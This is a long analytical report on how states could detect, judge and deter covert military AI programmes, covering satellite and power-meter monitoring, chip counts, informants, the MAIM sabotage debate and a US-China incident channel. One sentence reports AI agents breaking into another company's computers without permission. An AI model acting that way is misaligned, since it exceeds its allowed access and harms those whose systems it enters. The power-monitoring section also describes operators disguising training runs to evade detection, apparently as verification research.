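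The evidence for the 10-megawatt line is thin, because it comes from a single test by Joshua Clymer of a program that picks out data centres in satellite pictures. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all those below, but there were only four of these, and the largest drew 3.2 megawatts. Nobody was trying to hide the data centres in the test. Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than searching a whole country for one, which may be why FAS is more doubtful about finding unknown sites. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using satellites as a first filter and confirming what they find with other evidence.

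Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out a secret facility of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is hiding it. They stress that this range is very uncertain. Intelligence agencies may do better than researchers using public sources, since they have better sensors and can combine satellite pictures with intercepts and informants' reports.

Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimetres across and capture a building from the side, but they show only its outside, and a state can keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can help confirm a suspicion, even about an underground site, but only if somebody has already placed them nearby.

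Electricity records can point to a building that uses a lot of power day and night, but a rival would first have to get them from the utility, and many other businesses use power in a similar way. American officials identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, and the largest mine could draw up to 500 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock. A covert data centre that draws 10 megawatts is on a fairly short list of large users. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above that size, though this is probably an undercount. If the covert data centre draws only 100 kilowatts, it is one of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

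The data centre that a covert programme needs is also likely to get smaller. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and newer chips pack more computing into the same space. A programme that needs a conspicuous data centre today may in a few years fit into one that is hard to notice. A government that wants to deter large training projects by showing that it can see them may therefore be able to see them only for a limited time.

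### Counting the chips

A rival can also look for the chips. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million (78 percent) to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to small companies and unknown owners elsewhere.

Knowing who owns a chip is easier than knowing where it is. In a separate project limited to large sites, Epoch AI identified data centres that house about 3 million chips, only about 15 percent of the world total, though a wider search would find more.

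Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips to their owners and leave about a million unaccounted for. They take this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but the limit is very loose. A cluster of a million chips would have five times as many as Colossus and need at least 1,000 megawatts, so it would be much easier to find by its power and cooling than by missing sales records. The unaccounted-for chips are also probably scattered among many owners, some of whom are too small for anyone to have listed.

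The limit also assumes that the hidden programme uses chips with no known owner. That assumption makes sense for enforcing a ban on all large-scale training, since inspectors would be watching every chip they knew about. It is much less suited to military work today, because a state can ask a well-known company to train a military model on chips that appear in every public count, and sales records will not show this.

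Supply records may be more useful for tracking new chips than old ones, because so few companies can make the new ones. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. If these companies cooperated, somebody could follow each new chip from the factory to its destination. China could still make less advanced chips at home, and foreign governments would have to estimate how many.

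### Telling training from other work

If a rival finds a data centre, the chips inside may be training a new model or running a finished one for its users, which engineers call inference. Distinguishing the two is useful because training shows that somebody is trying to make something new.

Training makes a data centre's power use rise and fall about once a second, because the chips calculate together at high power and then pause to exchange results at lower power. Inference has no such steady rhythm because users' requests arrive at irregular times. The training rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so a test tuned to one fixed frequency soon loses it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a method from underwater listening and the search for gravitational waves to follow the signal as its frequency changes.

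In tests on simulated five-minute recordings of power use, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator was not trying to hide anything. It raised false alarms in 1 percent of the recordings that contained no training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so an ordinary electricity bill is not detailed enough.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute reading, a site that did no large-scale training would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 readings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined each day's readings and set a stricter standard, under which about one innocent site in a thousand would cause a false alarm. They also simulated eight ways an operator might try to hide training. The most effective one escaped detection in up to 73 percent of the five-minute readings, but the combined test still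 caught 87 percent of the training runs hidden this way within a day. In a small experiment, this method took 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

The results are promising, but nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre. The training part of the simulation follows published measurements, but the researchers had to design the inference part themselves. Other machines that work in a regular cycle can cause false alarms. Two other researchers, Gargiulo and Kulp, distinguished training from other work on real hardware with 97 percent accuracy, but they did it by clamping a fast probe around a chip's power cables.

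The method needs a power meter at a site that the rival has agreed to have monitored, so it cannot find a covert site. It was designed for inspectors who know where the data centre is and want to check what its owner has told them. It could help a state prove that it had stopped a programme, which Coe and Vaynman identified as a central difficulty in arms control. A power meter reveals fewer secrets than an inspector with access to the computers, so a government might accept it more readily.

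The method would help less against a programme that adapts an existing model for military use. This smaller kind of training, called fine-tuning, has its own rhythm, which the method can also detect. But an agreement might allow fine-tuning, and the method cannot reliably identify which job produces the rhythm or how big that job is, so a military adaptation could look much like a permitted commercial one.

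### Finding out what the work is for

China is building data centres openly. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) counted more than 250 for AI that had been built or announced by mid-2024, and projected a combined capacity more than seven times the official target for 2025. Strider sells intelligence, and announced projects do not always get built, but a foreign agency clearly has plenty of sites to consider. It is harder to work out which of them do military work, and a single site may do both military and civilian work for most of the day.

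Guards, fences and a military address suggest a military purpose but don't prove that anyone inside is training software for a weapon. To prove that, an agency needs evidence of who ordered the work, what data the developers use or where they will install the result. Contracts, emails and conversations are much more likely to contain this evidence than overhead images of the building.

The Insider, an investigative news outlet, says it obtained leaked documents on joint weapons work by Russia and China, including a signed protocol from talks in Moscow in June 2023. The documents reportedly cover satellites, air defence, armoured vehicles, aircraft and autonomous "swarm" munitions. If genuine, they show the work's purpose and who the partners are, which a satellite could not. They are weaker evidence of what the two countries have built, since a protocol records what officials agreed to attempt.

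Published research can also reveal a programme's purpose. Papers from Unit 96941, for example, described fitting a model to China's military networks. But a government can tell its researchers to stop publishing, and their silence is hard to interpret because they may have moved to secret work, changed jobs or had nothing to report.

Human sources may be the best way to learn about a secret laboratory. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to the most advanced AI research. An intelligence agency could plausibly track where many of them work. If several leading specialists left a university at once and stopped publishing, the agency would have a lead to investigate. Financial records might also reveal unusual hiring or chip rentals.

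Scher's paper considers a possible international ban on some kinds of AI research and lists 28 ways to support or check compliance. Several depend on people being willing to talk. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that their tips lead to, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for people who expose secret AI projects, perhaps with asylum for their families. An engineer who exposed a Chinese military project would still be taking a much greater risk than a banker who reported wrongdoing in New York.

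Informants also lie and make mistakes. An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball made up a story about mobile biological-weapons laboratories, which Colin Powell later repeated in his speech to the United Nations. An informant who wants asylum has a motive to make a dull programme sound alarming, and a case officer without technical training may not notice the exaggeration.

Intercepted messages can confirm what an informant reports. Managers' communications may be more useful than the machines' traffic, because chips training a model exchange enormous amounts of data over cables inside the building. Traffic between the data centre and the outside world is modest and irregular, and it need not look unusual.

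Human sources could become scarcer as AI systems take over more of the research, a shift Scher expects within the next several years. A project run by 20 people and thousands of AI agents would have fewer disgruntled employees than one with 500 engineers, and the owner could watch each of the 20 more easily. But the agents would need chips, so a large automated laboratory might be easier to find from its electricity use.

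Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed each side to monitor the other with satellites and other "national technical means", and forbade interference with them. No comparable treaty covers AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives inspectors the right to interview staff, but inspectors have no such right at AI laboratories. Even under that convention, no state has ever used its right to demand an inspection of any site at short notice.

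### Judging how good the result is

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. Many Western observers had believed Chinese developers were further behind. A week after the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI developers would need fewer chips than expected.

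DeepSeek had not hidden its work. It showed a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024, and in December it published a detailed paper on V3, the model on which it built R1. According to the paper, the main training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Outsiders therefore knew the company's name, its methods and roughly what equipment it had used, but what it achieved still surprised many of them.

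It is not publicly known whether intelligence agencies were as surprised as investors. But better satellite images would hardly have helped anyone predict R1. A cluster of 2,048 such chips needs only 2 or 3 megawatts, well below the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. DeepSeek also needed computing for earlier experiments, which this figure leaves out. Above all, observers had underestimated how much DeepSeek could get out of its chips, and counting buildings or chips would not have corrected that.

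Better methods can come from very small experiments. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that developers had worked out about half of the technical improvements behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

Many promising ideas fail when engineers scale them up, so a developer usually needs more equipment to test whether an idea works on a large model. A rival might therefore miss the invention but notice the larger tests that follow. This would give it some warning of a very large new model, but much less warning of a small model good enough to guide a drone.

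The most direct way to judge a model is to test it. Anyone could download R1 and try it within hours of its release. Scher's list includes testing declared developers' models for unexplained gains, which might suggest that the developers had used forbidden research. A rival can't test a military model that its owner never releases unless it steals a copy. Otherwise, it would have to find the model's test results or wait to see how the weapon performed.

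Even stolen test results might mislead a rival. A model that recognises 95 percent of tanks in clear pictures may do badly in smoke or when the tanks are covered with netting. Its owners may not know how it will perform in a war either. A rival that discovers the programme can therefore reveal that it knows what is being built long before it can judge how dangerous the system is. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would have to make that harder judgement in time to act on it.

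### The speculation about Beijing Military City

China is building a military command complex, which foreign commentators call Beijing Military City, about 20 miles southwest of Beijing. According to Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center*, it covers some 1,500 acres, about ten times the size of the Pentagon, and military experts expect it to replace the army's existing command centre in the Western Hills.

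In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster suggests that the site could also house a secret data centre for artificial general intelligence. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think-tank, but was giving a personal opinion. He points out that the site is large and closely guarded, and seems to have underground construction. He adds that developers prefer to train a very large model in one place because the chips have to exchange data quickly.

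All of this is possible, but we would also expect a command centre to be a large guarded site with underground rooms, so these features do little to favour one explanation over the other. Webster himself says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, though he describes his research as preliminary and non-specialist.

He adds that a government running a covert programme would try to hide the evidence. That is true, but a search that finds nothing should still make an analyst less suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a giant data centre at the site, and that a careful search would reveal its power or cooling equipment 60 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the estimate should fall to about 2 percent. An analyst who treats every empty image as a sign of hiding can never drop a mistaken suspicion.

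If Washington made the accusation publicly and it was wrong, China would struggle to disprove it. It would have to let foreigners walk around its new military headquarters, which no great power would do. Its refusal would look suspicious to anyone who already believed the accusation, much as Iraq's denials did. Evidence of heavy electrical connections, chip deliveries or the recruitment of AI specialists would make the accusation much stronger, particularly if the evidence came from separate sources.

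### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed in September that a false intelligence report had circulated through the American military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An agency looking for a secret AI programme could make the same kind of mistake.

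Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises a story first reported by CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

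Four people told CNN that American forces had moved to intercept the ship. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation shortly before it began, after they looked at the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

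The sources were anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor the regional command that supplied the original intelligence commented. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* exaggerates the story slightly. It says that the United States nearly attacked the ship, whereas the longer accounts describe a plan to stop and board it.

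If the account is right, the report looked more reliable than it was. It drew on both public information and intercepts, so a reader might have thought that two kinds of evidence agreed, when a single chatbot had made the identification. The standard format also hid how little anyone had checked. A second source can help as much as the worked example of false alarms showed, but only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes.

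An agency looking for a covert AI programme is likely to face the same temptation, because it may have to go through thousands of research papers, patents, shipping records and intercepted messages, and AI can do this much faster than people. The risk is greatest when the subject is technical and few readers can tell whether a chip, a chemical or a piece of software is what the report claims. Another article in Hindustan Times says that different parts of the American government use different AI tools and have no single standard for checking the tools' output.

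Officials could have settled the question about the ship by inspecting its cargo, though that would have been dangerous. There is no such simple way to check an accusation about a secret model. If the accuser is wrong, it may never find out, and the accused government may conclude that its rival is inventing an excuse to attack.

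## Proposals to deter AI programmes by detection and threat

Some strategists want states to deter one another's most dangerous AI projects by spying on them and threatening to sabotage them. The best-known scheme is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) models loosely on nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

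### The threat and the escalation ladder

MAIM is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built and controlled one might invent new weapons so fast that nobody else could resist, and if it lost control, everybody would be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals would rather disable such a project than wait, and that a government which expects this has less reason to start one.

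The greatest worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

They also think the threat of sabotage already exists, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. The largest data centres stand above ground, where nobody can defend them against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

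The possible attacks form an escalation ladder, from mildest to most violent. The first two columns below follow Hendrycks and colleagues. The third is an inference about what the target would learn from each attack, which matters if the attacker also wants to send a message.

| Rung | What the state does | What the target would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on developers' messages, devices and buildings | Usually nothing |
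| Covert sabotage | Steals the model, quietly spoils its training or makes chips fail more often | Poor results that might be ordinary faults |
| Overt cyberattack | Attacks a data centre or its power plant, or deletes code | The attack, but perhaps not the attacker |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or their power plants | The attack, and probably the attacker |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres or threatens things unrelated to AI | A wider conflict |

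Hendrycks and colleagues want states to improve their cyberattacks so that they never have to use missiles. They point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so sabotage can look like an ordinary failure. But engineers who blame a failed run on a bug will not recognise the sabotage as a warning. Covert sabotage may therefore delay a project without deterring anyone from starting another.

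This is one reason why each side's readiness to sabotage has to be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it and knows that the other does too. Another reason, given by Hendrycks and colleagues, is that an owner who has never heard of the ladder could take an attack on a data centre's cooling for the start of a war. Knowing the ladder allows the owner to recognise a limited attack on one project and gives some idea of what would come next.

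They also recommend that states build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. In their view, states should use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a commercial chatbot.

### What the rival has to believe

For this threat to work, a rival must believe that the threatening government has detected its project, could disable it, and would act because the project has crossed a line. The government can establish the first belief fairly easily by disclosing a project name or a date. Proving that it can disable the project is harder, because showing access to a network usually ends the access. The government must have announced beforehand where the line is, because intelligence about the project cannot show this.

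Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the rival sees an 80 percent chance that its project has been detected, a 60 percent chance that sabotage would then work, and a 50 percent chance that the other government would dare to try it. The rival then sees a 24 percent chance of losing the project. A disclosure that makes the rival certain it has been detected raises that chance only to 30 percent. If the rival also had proof that the sabotage would work, the chance would rise to 50 percent. Any further increase depends on how likely the rival thinks the other government is to try.

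MAIM would also cover only part of the problem of covert military AI, because it concerns enormous projects that might upset the balance of power and not small ones, such as a hidden team fitting a commercial model to a drone.

### What the spies could miss

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold accepts the logic of MAIM but doubts that the United States and China can see each other's projects well enough. He first objects that the chips, computing capacity and data centres they would watch are only proxies for progress, since better algorithms, new designs and more efficient use of data can matter just as much. He cites a report in *The Cipher Brief* that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek's R1 model. This suggests that R1 surprised the government as well as investors,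 though officials may not admit what their agencies told them.

He also worries that if a laboratory could go from a breakthrough to superintelligence in days, its rivals might not have time to confirm what was happening. A government that feared this might attack on weak evidence, and its rival, expecting an attack, might attack first.

Dispersal would make spying even harder. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, some of them spread over several sites. He thinks spying is easier for China for now, because security at Western laboratories is lax and China's government can watch its own researchers much more closely. However, Chinese companies release many of their models openly, so foreigners can learn something about those models.

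Finally, the spying itself could cause a crisis. The files an agent copies to measure a laboratory's progress can also be used to catch up with it, and the victim cannot tell why the agent took them. Each side also has a reason to spread false information that makes its own work look less advanced.

In Arnold's example of a false alarm, an American agency sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that the country is racing for superintelligence, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. Officials then start the sabotage plans.

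Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, respond to Arnold and several other critics. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangerous, but blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would frighten governments into rash acts with or without MAIM. They argue that MAIM would at least add inspections and agreed steps. They also say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

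The reply on speed is reasonable but uncertain, since nobody has observed a recursion. The reply on visibility is only partly convincing. Governments would misjudge each other in any race, but a government with no sabotage plan can respond to a false alarm by asking questions or speeding up its own research. A government that has promised to sabotage any project that crosses a certain line will feel pressure to follow through even when its analysts are wrong.

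### Where to draw the line

David Abecassis raises a different difficulty in *Refining MAIM*. He argues that a deterrent needs a line that the rival must cross to reach the forbidden result, that the other side can monitor, and that both can understand. The essay is part of a series that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI-safety organisation, publishes as its writers' own views.

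Hendrycks has proposed drawing such a line at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. Abecassis thinks this comes far too late, because a state that waited for the fleet to appear would have almost no margin for error. A developer could also approach the line gradually, automating a little more each month, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. An earlier line would be hard to place, because a model trained to write ordinary software may turn out to be good at AI research too, and its developers can improve it considerably after training.

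He also argues that the plan for inspections is circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to sabotage forbidden projects, but it may need the inspections to know which projects are forbidden. To avoid this problem, it would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, which looks a lot like blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never needed exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons if it were destructive enough. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Governments could start with a vague red line and clarify it through talks.

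This answers part of the objection, since a vague red line can discourage a rival from approaching it. But the power grid is a poor comparison, because everyone notices a blackout, whereas a laboratory could automate its research without any outward sign. A rival may also act without crossing the line, as Chinese intruders did when they spent years inside American infrastructure without switching anything off.

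Abecassis would rather draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Outsiders could monitor these activities much more easily, but the line would also restrict a great deal of harmless AI, a drawback he acknowledges. Neither government is likely to accept such a line at present.

### Whether the threat outweighs the prize

Hendrycks and Khoja quote what may be the most damaging criticism, made by three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. They argue that a government threatened with sabotage might as well pursue superintelligence, because giving up the project and losing it to sabotage have "essentially the same costs".

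Under Debs and Monteiro's condition for deterring a secret investment, the larger the gain, the higher the chance of losing the project has to be. To use invented figures again, if the cost stays at 3 but the gain rises from 10 to 100, that chance has to rise from 70 to 97 percent to deter a government from starting. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the prize as lasting dominance over everyone else. The more a government believes this, the closer to certain sabotage has to be to deter it.

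Sabotage is unlikely to be that reliable. Abecassis points out that developers watch a training run closely and can restore a copy saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. He admits that this is a small sample. If sabotage only delays a project, the threat has to include punishment, such as attacks on assets unrelated to AI, which greatly increases the danger of war.

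Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a government would dare to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works, they say, partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim usually knows who launched it, and enough weapons survive to hit back. These advantages are all weaker under MAIM. A rival can also deter the sabotage. In 2018 the American government suggested that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

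Wildeford and Delaney also question whether superintelligence would bring dominance. When they wrote, they thought China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model. The United States might refuse to be deterred. It could respond to the threat of sabotage by hardening its data centres, threatening massive retaliation for any attack on them, and becoming more secretive so that its progress is difficult to judge.

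Hendrycks and Khoja object to the comparison with nuclear retaliation. In their scheme a state acts before the rival succeeds, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme, so it does not need to survive a first strike or identify an attacker. The RAND researchers had implied that a threat of sabotage is aggressive, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the aggressor is the government that seeks total dominance. They also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that could not be deterred, because it would push the rival towards less risky methods, make it spend money on protection and slow it down.

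Nuclear retaliation is the wrong standard for MAIM, but Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The claim that MAIM would still be useful if it failed to deter also changes the scheme's purpose. A state that slows down a project it could not prevent gains time, which may be valuable, but it does so through sabotage rather than deterrence.

They also say that a rival which hardens its data centres and refuses to negotiate would be confirming its hostile intentions, but a government that has just been threatened with sabotage has an obvious defensive reason to harden them. If the side that made the threat takes this as proof of hostility, the threat will have produced the evidence that seems to justify carrying it out.

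The objection about exact red lines is therefore weaker than it first appears, and the comparison with nuclear retaliation does little to undermine MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja do not adequately answer the objections that a large enough prize can outweigh the harm from any likely sabotage, that a nuclear power can deter others from sabotaging it, and that a false alarm could trigger an attack. These three objections also apply most directly to the United States and China.

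### China's fear for its missiles

A government that reveals how far it can see into a rival's military AI may alarm the rival about its nuclear weapons, which are much more important. Chris Buckley's review of more than 100 recent Chinese military and civilian studies, published in the *New York Times* on 23 November 2026, provides some evidence on this. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* that Chinese military researchers fear AI will help American forces find, track and strike China's nuclear missiles.

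China has about 620 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed and thousands more in stockpiles. China relies on enough of its missiles surviving a first strike to retaliate. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and it test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine in July. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told a newspaper that China fears the United States could strike as soon as a weapon left its hiding place or began to move, according to the Taiwanese report *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？* (聯合新聞網).

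Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing described a scenario in which AI and other technologies could shorten American decisions about nuclear weapons from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Nobody has shown that the United States can do this. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) also cautions that the review does not show that AI can already locate China's missiles, particularly mobile or hidden ones, and contains no official statement from Beijing.

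These studies are better evidence of what worries Chinese researchers than of what China's leaders would do. Officers who want a larger budget have a reason to describe the threat vividly, and they know foreigners read what they publish. But the fear seems plausible, because Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say advanced AI might be able to locate every mobile missile launcher. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that such risks are a major consideration in China's strategic thinking.

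Military AI projects can directly involve nuclear forces. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* reports that the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles, is studying how AI could help those missiles get past enemy defences. If the United States learned of a secret project of this kind and quoted an internal document to prove it, American officials might intend only to discourage the project. But Chinese officials would learn that a foreign agency could read the Rocket Force's files, and might wonder whether it also knew where the missiles were.

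They might also doubt their own data. Two Chinese military institutes warned this year that AI could amplify false information and distort decisions at every level of command. A display of access would make that worry more concrete. China might then disperse its missiles further or let local commanders launch them, as some vulnerable teams did in the war game on nuclear command networks.

China already has a motive to hide and disperse its missiles, so one disclosure might make little difference. The studies concern American weapons and sensors, so they are only indirect evidence of how China would react to the exposure of its own AI projects. Still, a government that wants to expose a military AI programme would be wise to avoid those connected to nuclear forces, or at least to use evidence from published papers or satellite pictures, which does not suggest that it has entered the rival's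 networks.

### Public rules and private accusations

Two governments can establish common knowledge in private if the right people are in the room. But a government that publicly states what kind of project it would sabotage reaches every official on the other side at once, including those a private message might never reach. It also finds it harder to deny the statement later.

An accusation about a particular laboratory reveals intelligence, unlike a general statement of this kind. If the accusation is public, Carson's objection about saving face also applies. Wildeford and Delaney note the same difficulty for the United States, where opponents could portray any concession to a Chinese threat as weakness. It therefore seems best to announce the line publicly and make specific accusations privately. Even then, the accused may ask how the accuser knows, as the American warning to India in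 1995 showed.

A private accusation needs a channel that both sides trust. The United States and China have begun to build one, though for a different purpose.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

At the end of a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, the White House announced two arrangements with China on AI. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) describes a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, which was to meet again by November, and a separate channel for incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.

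The announcement omitted most of the details the channel would need to work. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal mainly with accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely reason for using it would be an AI agent that broke into computers in either country without permission, as OpenAI's agents had done at the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution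 included deliberate AI attacks among the possible incidents, and said that any incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

A government that uses the channel this way reports trouble with its own systems. Telling a rival that its secret programme has been detected is a very different message, and neither government has published anything that suggests the channel is for that. The channel could still help if a disclosure or an act of sabotage went wrong. A government whose training run had failed for no clear reason could ask whether the other side was responsible, although it would have little reason to believe a denial.

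On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", he said, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

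Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Chinese state media reported, more loosely, that Xi had told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither side had explained how the understanding would work when Udinmwen (2026) covered it on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

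The understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and led to no official talks. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and President Putin also announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but reportedly did not discuss AI in nuclear weapons. No formal session of the AI dialogue seems to have been publicly reported by the end of November.

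A promise to keep humans involved would be very hard to check from outside, because it concerns how people use a weapon's software. If American intelligence found a Chinese weapon that could attack without human approval, the promise would at least let the United States accuse China of breaking it. But China could reply that a commander had approved the operation as a whole, and that reply might be valid because no written text defines "involved".

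### The case for agreed monitoring

In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers what a written agreement with monitoring might look like. In his example, the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing. Data centres would keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and a technical body run by both governments would compare these records with counts of chips. Both sides could continue developing AI, but each would have warning of what the other was about to do.

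Such an agreement would make exposure simpler. A secret run above the limit would be a clear violation, so the state that found it would not have to persuade anyone that the project was dangerous. The state could also give its evidence to the technical body in confidence, instead of having to either make it public or stay silent.

Daley is cautious about whether it could work, and draws three warnings from the history of arms control. The first is the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe between proving compliance and keeping secrets. A monitor might learn how fast a country could mobilise its computing and which sites do military work. He adds that better technology may not help, because AI that is good at spotting a forbidden run is also good at working out other secrets from the same records, including records stored years earlier.

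His remaining warning is that how much proof is enough is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but no seismologist had calculated either number. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. Later opponents of a full ban could always point out, correctly, that a country might muffle an explosion in a large enough cavern, but this did little to show whether anyone could do it in practice without being caught.

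Daley expects these problems to make one another worse. A government that fears espionage restricts the monitors, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Its critics abroad use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the government's fear of espionage. He proposes to slow this cycle with monitoring that separates proof of compliance from other information and lets the inspected country check what the monitors kept. Nobody has shown that this can be done against a hostile state. He also wants both countries to test the equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades.

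The monitoring would also have to detect a forbidden training run before somebody finished and copied the model, because after that it would be too late to prevent anything. It would still miss smaller military projects. Daley accepts that a limit on training will not capture every advance, since developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing time for each problem.

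The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think-tank, rejects the comparison with arms control. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that countries compete over the chips, factories, energy and skilled people behind it, which no treaty can count and cap like missiles. Daley's proposal avoids some of this criticism because it caps nothing, but it still relies on an amount of computing that will become less meaningful as methods improve.

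He also sees little reason for a country to join if it expects a lasting advantage from being ahead, since a warning helps the country behind catch up. Trump said much the same in September, when he put the American lead at a year or more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters.
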